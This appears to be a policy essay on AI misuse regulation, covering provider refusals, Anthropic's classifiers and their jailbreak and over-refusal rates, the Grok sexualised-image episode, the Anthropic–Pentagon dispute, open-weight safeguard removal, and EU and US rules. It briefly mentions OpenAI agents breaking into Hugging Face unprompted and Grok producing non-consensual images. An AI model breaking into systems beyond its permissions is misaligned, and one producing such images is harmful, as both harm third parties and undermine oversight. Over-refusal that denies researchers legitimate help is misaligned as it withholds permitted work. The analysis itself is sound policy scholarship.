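Canada introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* says that chatbot services would have to "implement emergency measures in crisis situations", which might include calling the police. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* says that the bill would not make companies search proactively for harmful content and leaves key details to later regulations. A Canadian civil-liberties group argues in the Epoch Times that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue would push companies to do more than the law requires. That is a danger if the regulations don't say when to call the police. A parliamentary committee was still examining the bill in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

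California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to direct suicidal users to crisis services but does not require them to report anyone to the police. The US federal reporting statute covers sexual crimes against children, not planned shootings.

Legislators could adapt that statute to violence. A provider would have to report a user once a trained reviewer concluded that the user posed a serious risk of killing or badly injuring someone, even if the user had named no victim or date. The law would not require providers to search for such users, and it would protect them if they made an honest mistake in reporting or not reporting someone. If British Columbia is right that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral, such a law would probably have required one in June 2025. On the facts OpenAI admits, the answer is less clear, because its reviewers were asking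 whether an attack was imminent.

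## Refusing capabilities, customers or uses

By the time a provider bans a user or calls the police, the user has already had the model's help. A provider can also refuse beforehand, in five ways:

- The model declines a request. Its training, or separate software that screens prompts and replies, stops the answer and leaves the rest of the account alone. This prevents help when the request itself shows the danger. It costs honest people an answer whenever the screening is wrong, and a patient wrongdoer may get through by splitting the question into innocent-looking pieces.
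- The developer leaves out a capability or removes it. It might keep papers on making viruses more contagious out of the training data. Nobody can trick a model into revealing what it never learned, but vaccine researchers lose that help too.
- The developer supplies a powerful model only to vetted customers. This keeps out anonymous criminals, along with small firms that lack the right paperwork. A thief may still steal a vetted customer's credentials.
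- The provider turns a customer away, as Anthropic does with companies whose majority owners are based in China. That prevents everything the customer might have done with the model, harmful or not, unless it finds another supplier.
- The contract forbids a use that the law allows. The customer keeps the model for its other work. But if the provider can't see what the customer does, the ban works only if the customer honours it.

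### The case for refusing in advance

Compensation and account bans work fairly well for the debt-collection fraud, because a court can order someone to repay a debtor's $400. They would be nearly useless after an engineered pandemic, when the damages would exceed what any company could pay and the provider might learn of the misuse only when people fell ill. A monitoring system that caught 99 of 100 attempts would still have failed if the last one succeeded. Supporters of refusal therefore argue that the provider should refuse nearly everyone who asks for help that could lead to such harms, even though almost all of them are honest.

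The argument needs more than a frightening worst case, because that alone would also justify destroying chemistry textbooks. As with Kraakman's gatekeepers, the model has to offer something hard to get elsewhere. The loss to honest users also has to be smaller than the danger averted, and some of that loss may also be irreversible, since people may die if a refusal delays a vaccine by a month.

### Dangerous biology

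The argument is strongest for biological weapons. A pathogen can spread far beyond its first victims, and a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Few people legitimately need step-by-step help making a virus deadlier, so refusing to provide it does the public little harm.

It is less clear how much models add to an attacker's chances. In one trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 partly because of this result. But writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. The research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus, and those with AI models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those using the internet alone. Both trials used models from 2025. Today's are far more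 capable, so the second result is not very reassuring.

Anthropic's main technical safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested an early version on 10,000 machine-written attempts to trick Claude. The attempts succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers also raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a redesigned version refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

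At those rates, 10 million harmless messages would produce about 38,000 wrongful refusals with the early version and 5,000 with the later one. The rates are averages over all Claude users, most of whom never ask about viruses, so a virologist would run into refusals far more often.

OpenAI introduced a similar system in July 2025. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the answer would be dangerous.

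Both companies have tried to reduce the burden on scientists by vetting them. Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for life-science researchers it has verified, and OpenAI announced a special-access programme for vetted institutions in August 2025. The experience of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows why such programmes are necessary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that in 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to allow uses suited to its mission. A public-health agency is about the easiest customer to vet, so a graduate student in a small laboratory might wait much longer for a similar fix.

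### Hacking tools that defenders need

Blanket refusal makes less sense for hacking, because defenders and attackers ask much the same questions. If models refused both groups, criminals could turn to open-weight models while law-abiding defenders went without help. Most cyberattacks also cause damage that victims can partly repair, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people.

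Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore offered their strongest hacking capabilities to approved defenders. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to deploy its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior US officials before making the model available outside the company, and later gave government partners access.

In August OpenAI added Blue and Red tiers to its programme, Daybreak, along with a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber that readily complies with requests for authorised research into software flaws, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. A blue team defends a network, and a red team attacks it with the owner's permission. Only approved users can get the model. In September OpenAI announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* that it would commit $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support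 for people who protect essential services. The subsidy matters because vetted access otherwise favours rich organisations, and a rural water company may have more trouble protecting itself than a bank does.

These programmes give defenders time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI before comparable attacking capabilities become widely available. That is a good reason to restrict access for some months, but a developer would struggle to justify the restrictions once anyone could download an equally capable model. Vetting customers also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July with no outside customer involved.

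### What happened when Grok did not refuse

xAI's model Grok can answer users publicly on the social network X. From late December 2025, people replied to photographs of women, most of them strangers, and asked Grok to show them in bikinis or transparent underwear. Grok often did so and posted the result where anyone could see it. Some of the pictures showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. From this it estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The Center counted pictures of people in swimwear and didn't see the prompts, so its total includes some images that the subject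 had agreed to or that began as beach photographs. Even if most of the 3 million were like this, hundreds of thousands of others would remain.

On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this only turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Five days later X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. When Reuters journalists then tested Grok on photographs of themselves and colleagues, it still produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts, even though some of the prompts warned that the subject did not consent.

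Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general opened another two days later and soon ordered xAI to stop. The European Commission began formal proceedings on 26 January.

Refusal would have been easy to justify here. The request named the picture and the clothes to remove, so the danger was plain. xAI hosted the model and its sister service published the results, so xAI could have stopped each image before anyone saw it. Few people would have lost anything worthwhile. xAI could ban a user afterwards, or sue him as it later did in another case, but neither would remove the copies strangers had already made.

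### Anthropic's limits on military use

Grok's images were illegal in many places. The US Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic over the company's refusal to permit two uses that the department says only the law should limit.

The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, since March 2025. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

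Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake might be grave. He also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

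The department answered that a supplier should have no veto over operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

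On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

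The formal designation followed in early March under two laws. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but invoked a rarely used supply-chain statute. Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other.

### What the courts decided

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she thought an openly stated contract term posed no such risk. She noted that Hegseth had been ready to treat the company as essential to national security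 days before he called it a threat, and that Michael emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say "we are very close here" on a new contract.

Lin also found that Anthropic could not enforce its two limits by technical means. It couldn't read the department's prompts, or change or switch off a model the department had already deployed. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

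The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the other law, passed in 2018. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

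Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied partly on restrictions built into Claude itself. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas. The majority found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's opinions. The judges in the majority worried about constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

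Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The rulings conflict less on the facts than they seem to. Anthropic can't access a deployed model, but a model trained to decline certain requests will keep declining them wherever it runs, and a commander could reasonably worry about that. Still, the department tests each model before using it, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unreliability is a good reason to buy from another supplier but a weaker reason to use a power designed to counter sabotage. If it were enough, the government could use that power against every AI supplier.

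Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026), but there were no reports of a decision by early December. The designation upheld in Washington therefore stands for now, while Lin's ruling blocks the other designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

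*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department had shifted 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September. In early October the BBC learned that the department had stopped using the company's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, says the switch had no operational impact. He had a commercial interest in saying so, because Palantir's own military software had relied on Claude.

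### Whether a company should forbid what the law allows

The first argument against Anthropic's limits is that elected officials should decide how the government uses AI. Voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can stop both when they break the law, but nobody elected Amodei. If he thinks existing surveillance law is too weak, he can say so in public and ask Congress to change it, as any citizen can. Writing his preferred law into a contract lets him avoid having to persuade anyone. People who like these limits might object if another supplier forbade the use of its model to enforce environmental rules or investigate tax evasion, both of which are lawful.

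Soldiers also need equipment that works when they need it. People disagree about what counts as "mass surveillance" or "autonomous", and an officer can't stop during an attack to ask the supplier's lawyer what a clause means. Having to call the supplier for permission would be even worse. The problem grows as armed forces come to depend on a few suppliers, because if those suppliers all adopted the same restriction, they would in effect outlaw something the legislature chose to permit.

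On the other side, a law that permits something doesn't oblige anyone to help with it. A doctor may decline to take part in a lawful execution, and a printer may turn down a lawful pamphlet. A supplier that knowingly helps with what it believes is a serious wrong can be complicit even if no court would punish it. Anthropic declined to supply one product for two purposes. This did not stop the government from doing anything, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors.

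A manufacturer may also know things about its product that the customer doesn't. A tyre company doesn't usurp the state by stating that its tyres are unsafe above a certain speed. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rested largely on such knowledge. Its objection to surveillance rests more on values, but there the law has a gap. An agency may lawfully hold far more records about citizens than its staff could ever read. People have relied on that limit without noticing it, and a model removes it because it can read all the records. The agency's own lawyers also make the first decision about what is lawful, and in classified work outsiders may never find out what they decided.

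Both answers have merit, but the better view is that a company may set such limits if it states them precisely before the sale and doesn't reinterpret them during an operation. The customer can then plan around the limits or buy elsewhere. A right to approve individual uses would be much harder to defend because it would put the company in the chain of command. The government may decline to buy a restricted product, but if it can also ruin the seller for offering one, few sellers will be candid about what their products can't safely do. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic makes a similar point in its petition.

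The dispute also shows that a contractual refusal may prevent little. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Israel's Unit 8200 had other options after Microsoft cut it off. The department can ask another supplier for uses that Anthropic forbids. Like Glover's scientist who turns down the weapons job, Anthropic can say that it took no part in the work, but not that it stopped it.

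### Releasing open weights

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up four of the five kinds of refusal. It can't vet or turn away people who download copies from strangers. It can write limits into a licence, but a criminal will ignore them. It can train the model to decline dangerous requests, but anyone with modest skill and computing power can undo that training. Only leaving out the capability has much chance of lasting.

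O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, and lost no noticeable ability in other subjects. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker who already has the right papers can get around the filtering. Hacking is also harder to filter out, because a model that can write software has learned much of what it needs to attack it.

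Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the developer's responsibility lies mostly in deciding whether to release them. That decision should depend on what the model could do after a hostile expert had modified it. OpenAI tried to find this out before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, by training one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it was only slightly better than open models that people could already download. That was a reasonable basis for release. But if every developer adds only a little to what the last one published, no single release looks dangerous by this comparison, even though together they may add a lot of dangerous capability.

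A careful developer could also offer a new model through hosted access for some months before releasing its weights. It would see how people tried to misuse the model while it could still stop them, and could withhold the weights if the results were bad. This would delay the considerable benefits of openness. Researchers can inspect an open model, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to anyone, and no company can later forbid a lawful use of it.

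After release, it would be unfair to judge the developer as if it were still serving each user, since it has no account to close when the debt-collection founders confess. Someone who removes the safeguards and passes the model on should take over much of the responsibility for what follows. The developer can still warn the public about a danger it discovers, ask cloud hosts to stop running the model, and take down its own copy. But if it published the model knowing that a few days' work would make it a competent guide to making a pathogen, it isn't excused because it can no longer prevent misuse.

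## Co-regulation by government and providers

Developers usually decide alone whether to publish a model's weights or restrict the model to vetted customers. Co-regulation involves outsiders in that decision, because government sets the developer's duties and an outside body checks its work.

Co-regulation differs from self-regulation and direct command in how it would treat the alerts that a provider's software raises about suspicious customers. Under self-regulation, the provider decides how many reviewers to employ. Under direct command, a statute might require one reviewer for every 500 alerts a week, which is easy to enforce but could be out of date within a year. Under co-regulation, the law would require the provider to deal promptly with serious alerts. The provider would write its own procedure, and an auditor would test it, perhaps by opening accounts and asking the model for help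 with fraud.

### Penalties that rise when cooperation fails

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should start with persuasion and get tougher only if a company doesn't cooperate. They draw the regulator's options as a pyramid. Most cases should end at the wide base, where officials talk to the company. The higher levels are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator eases off if the company reforms.

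Ayres and Braithwaite think this works better than constant punishment or constant persuasion because companies' motives are mixed. Managers who want to obey the law stop volunteering information to a regulator that punishes every mistake, while cynical ones exploit a regulator that never punishes. The severe penalties at the top make the early conversations effective, since a manager who gets the first phone call knows what could follow. Intermediate penalties are also needed, because a company knows that a regulator whose only power is to close it won't do so over a late report.

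They also propose "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own safety rules, the regulator approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence.

### What legislators have to decide

Legislators are slow to write standards and know little about the technology, while companies know a great deal about it but have an interest in lenient rules. Independent experts can draft the standards after hearing from both, though they depend on the companies for much of their information.

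Co-regulation also requires someone to audit the provider. An auditor that the provider chooses and pays has an incentive to be lenient so that it is hired again. Government inspectors don't have that problem, but governments struggle to recruit people who understand advanced models. A sensible compromise is for the regulator to choose the auditor and the provider to pay.

A government can penalize a company for a bad result or for breaking a promise. If it penalizes only violations of rules the company wrote itself, the company has a reason to promise very little, unless a regulator has to approve the rules first.

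Finally, legislators can offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. This gives companies a reason to accept inspection, and it partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages them from investigating risks. The protection might be complete immunity, or only a presumption that the company took reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. A presumption is easier to defend, because an audit of a provider's general procedures can't take into account complaints that arrive after it.

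A safe harbour also does little for a company that would face no liability without it. US copyright law protects internet companies from damages if, among other things, they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. After *Cox*, companies have much less reason to qualify for that protection. If courts extended the ruling to fraud, a legislature would have little to offer model providers in exchange for policing their customers better.

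### The European Union's rules

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* explains, they must also give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, including the provider's usage policy. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

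Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering.

Neither article directly addresses customers who commit crimes. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, and that most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), and the Commission published it in July 2025.

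Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to do several things that bear on misuse:

- Before release, it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must take measures such as withholding the model, restricting its use or recalling it.
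- It adopts safeguards that can withstand deliberate attack. The suggested ones include filtering the training data, screening prompts and replies, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users.
- After release, it keeps monitoring the model. The suggested methods include collecting information about breaches of its usage policy and the harm that followed, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model.
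- It gives independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and doesn't retaliate if they publish what they find.
- It sends the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report that lists the topics on which the model should refuse instructions.

This covers nearly every method providers already use to refuse or police misuse, but they still have a lot of discretion. The safeguards and monitoring methods are examples, so a provider can choose others if it can justify them. The chapter is also about disasters. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation on a large scale or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but ordinary fraud against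 a few hundred people would not be one.

The EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice discourages companies from employing too few reviewers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign people to oversee each risk, manage it, support and monitor that work, and provide assurance that it is done properly. The company must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An official can then ask a named manager why, for example, an alert about a pathogen went unread for three weeks.

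Signing the Code creates at most a partial safe harbour. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But as Samwald and colleagues acknowledge, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. It also doesn't stop a victim from suing.

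In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. These companies must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

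### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

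The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents and how they had changed their practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

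Ayres and Braithwaite would have a regulator begin this way, with questions and a reminder of what it could do later. The Commission might not recall a leading model, because thousands of European businesses would lose a service they rely on. Fines are a more believable threat. The Commission has also focused more on what models did by themselves than on what customers did with them.

### The debt collector under EU rules

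Suppose the debt-collection start-up were in Dublin. The provider would have to give it documentation that includes a usage policy banning fraud, and the founders would ignore the policy. As Klyman observed, the Act requires developers to disclose their policies but not to enforce them. The Act's systemic-risk duties wouldn't help either, because the start-up's fraud is far too small to count as a systemic risk.

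The Act also regulates the businesses that use AI. Its strictest rules for them apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess a person's creditworthiness but not those that only write payment demands. The start-up would come under these rules if it also used the model to score debtors' credit. Legislators have delayed the rules, which Gardhouse and colleagues say will start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

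The most promising provision is the Act's ban on AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause them significant harm. A false demand is deceptive, but losing $400 may not count as significant harm, though it might for someone who then can't pay the rent. Even then, the obvious target would be the start-up, which chose to deceive people.

The Act does not clearly require the provider to close the account after the thirty complaints. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, but a complaint to the office about this fraud would probably fail, because the provider would not have broken the Act. Legislators could add a narrow duty to investigate well-documented complaints. The EU already has a similar rule for services that host other people's content, which can lose their protection from liability if they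 know about illegal material and leave it up.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is close to enforced self-regulation. It covers developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. But no regulator has to approve the plan, so a company's lawyers might advise it to keep its promises vague.

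SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This includes a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so the law indirectly covers some misuse by customers by making developers explain and carry out their own precautions. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Even if the law had been in force in June 2025, it would not have required OpenAI to report Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, because a user's violent messages do not meet its narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

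New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois SB 315 also focuses on developers' own safety duties, unlike SB 3444, the Illinois proposal to limit their liability.

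### Washington's draft bill and voluntary accord

The Senate's draft from autumn 2026 would override the state laws and go further than they do. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Stan. Senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, said he was working on biological and nuclear threats. The bill might therefore cover customers who wanted help with weapons but not with scams. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

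Other senators had competing plans. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group led by Chris Coons and Katie Britt proposed disclosure rules that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. The House speaker signalled that the House would not act before the November elections. Uuk's newsletter cites a Financial Times report that Democrats then won both chambers, so the new Congress may well start again with different bills.

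The Trump administration has preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, and the vice president praised this approach when the White House announced its accord with the industry on 29 September (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described several layers of oversight, in which companies review their own risks, outside auditors check them, and boards of directors read the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

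The original accord had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in early December to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and aim for an independent board committee to meet, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

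The White House wants controls that stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These controls are a response to agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. The published commitments don't mention misuse by customers. A company could also ask its auditor to examine how it handles fraud alerts, but it doesn't have to.

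Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding". In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, it has only the base of the pyramid. Public promises still have some value, because shareholders and customers can complain when a company breaks one, and the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken promise as deceptive.

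| Arrangement | Outside check | Strongest penalty | Customers' misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office and independent evaluators | Large fines or recall of the model | Covered if it could cause systemic harm |
| California SB 53 | No audit; incident reports to the state | $1 million per violation | Covered for the gravest harms, through the developer's own plan |
| New York RAISE Act | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Much as in California |
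| Senate draft | Government tests, details in dispute | Blocked release | Probably only catastrophic uses |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | None | Not mentioned |

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a different division of work in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, but that companies lack the legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear. Their system would work roughly as follows:

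1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate at which a model may give usable help to fraudsters.
2. It licenses private companies to act as regulators.
3. Every AI developer must buy the services of one of them and obey its rules.
4. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the government's target.
5. The government checks their results and takes away the licence of any regulator whose clients keep missing the target.

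A private regulator would have more power than an auditor, because it would write rules and discipline its clients. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to risky securities while earning fees from the banks that issued them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of lenient regulators losing their licences to prevent this, but that works only if the government can measure how well each regulator is doing. Testers posing as fraudsters could give it a reasonably good measure of how often models help with fraud. Protection against engineered pandemics would be much harder to measure, since years without one might be due to good regulation or just luck.

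California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version of this idea. The state would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models. As introduced, the bill would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. It did not pass that year.

Under this bargain, a developer would accept continuous inspection in return for knowing what the law expected of it, and inspection might prevent harm that a lawsuit could only compensate for afterwards. But the bargain would also make it harder for victims to win compensation. If OpenAI had held a certificate, the families in Tumbler Ridge could have lost their negligence claims even if they proved that managers had ignored a warning about a particular user. A fairer version would treat certification as evidence of reasonable care, and withdraw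 that benefit once employees knew about a specific danger.

### Capture, paperwork and small providers

Critics of co-regulation worry that companies will take over writing the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the discretion the EU gives providers, and industry's part in setting standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents. The Code's signatories also have their own taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Companies that refused to sign and people harmed by a model have no seat on it.

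Shutting companies out would produce rules that don't fit the technology, so Ayres and Braithwaite would bring in a third party instead. They would give public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations, and the right to sue a company if the regulator won't. The EU has gone part of the way with its AI Act Advisory Forum, which elected two co-chairs in November, one from a digital-rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company, according to Uuk. But a forum that only gives advice can't do much about a regulator that has become too friendly with the industry, and the right to sue would be a stronger protection.

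Another worry is that companies will produce documents without making their products safer. US aviation regulators let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work for its 737 MAX, and did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three European organisations similarly complain that the Act's most demanding obligations for AI providers rest on what the providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

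Documents are useful if somebody checks what is in them. The Code requires a provider to send the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. It also generally requires outside evaluations, which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes as an answer to companies "grading their own homework". The American nuclear industry is an encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits the institute with improving safety, but he thinks it depended on a government regulator that could step in when an operator ignored the inspectors. The White House accord provides for inspectors but not for a regulator with that power.

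Compliance costs fall hardest on small providers. A $2 million audit takes 0.02% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% for one with $10 million. Legislators have mostly responded by setting thresholds, such as California's revenue limit, and the Code lets smaller companies report in less detail.

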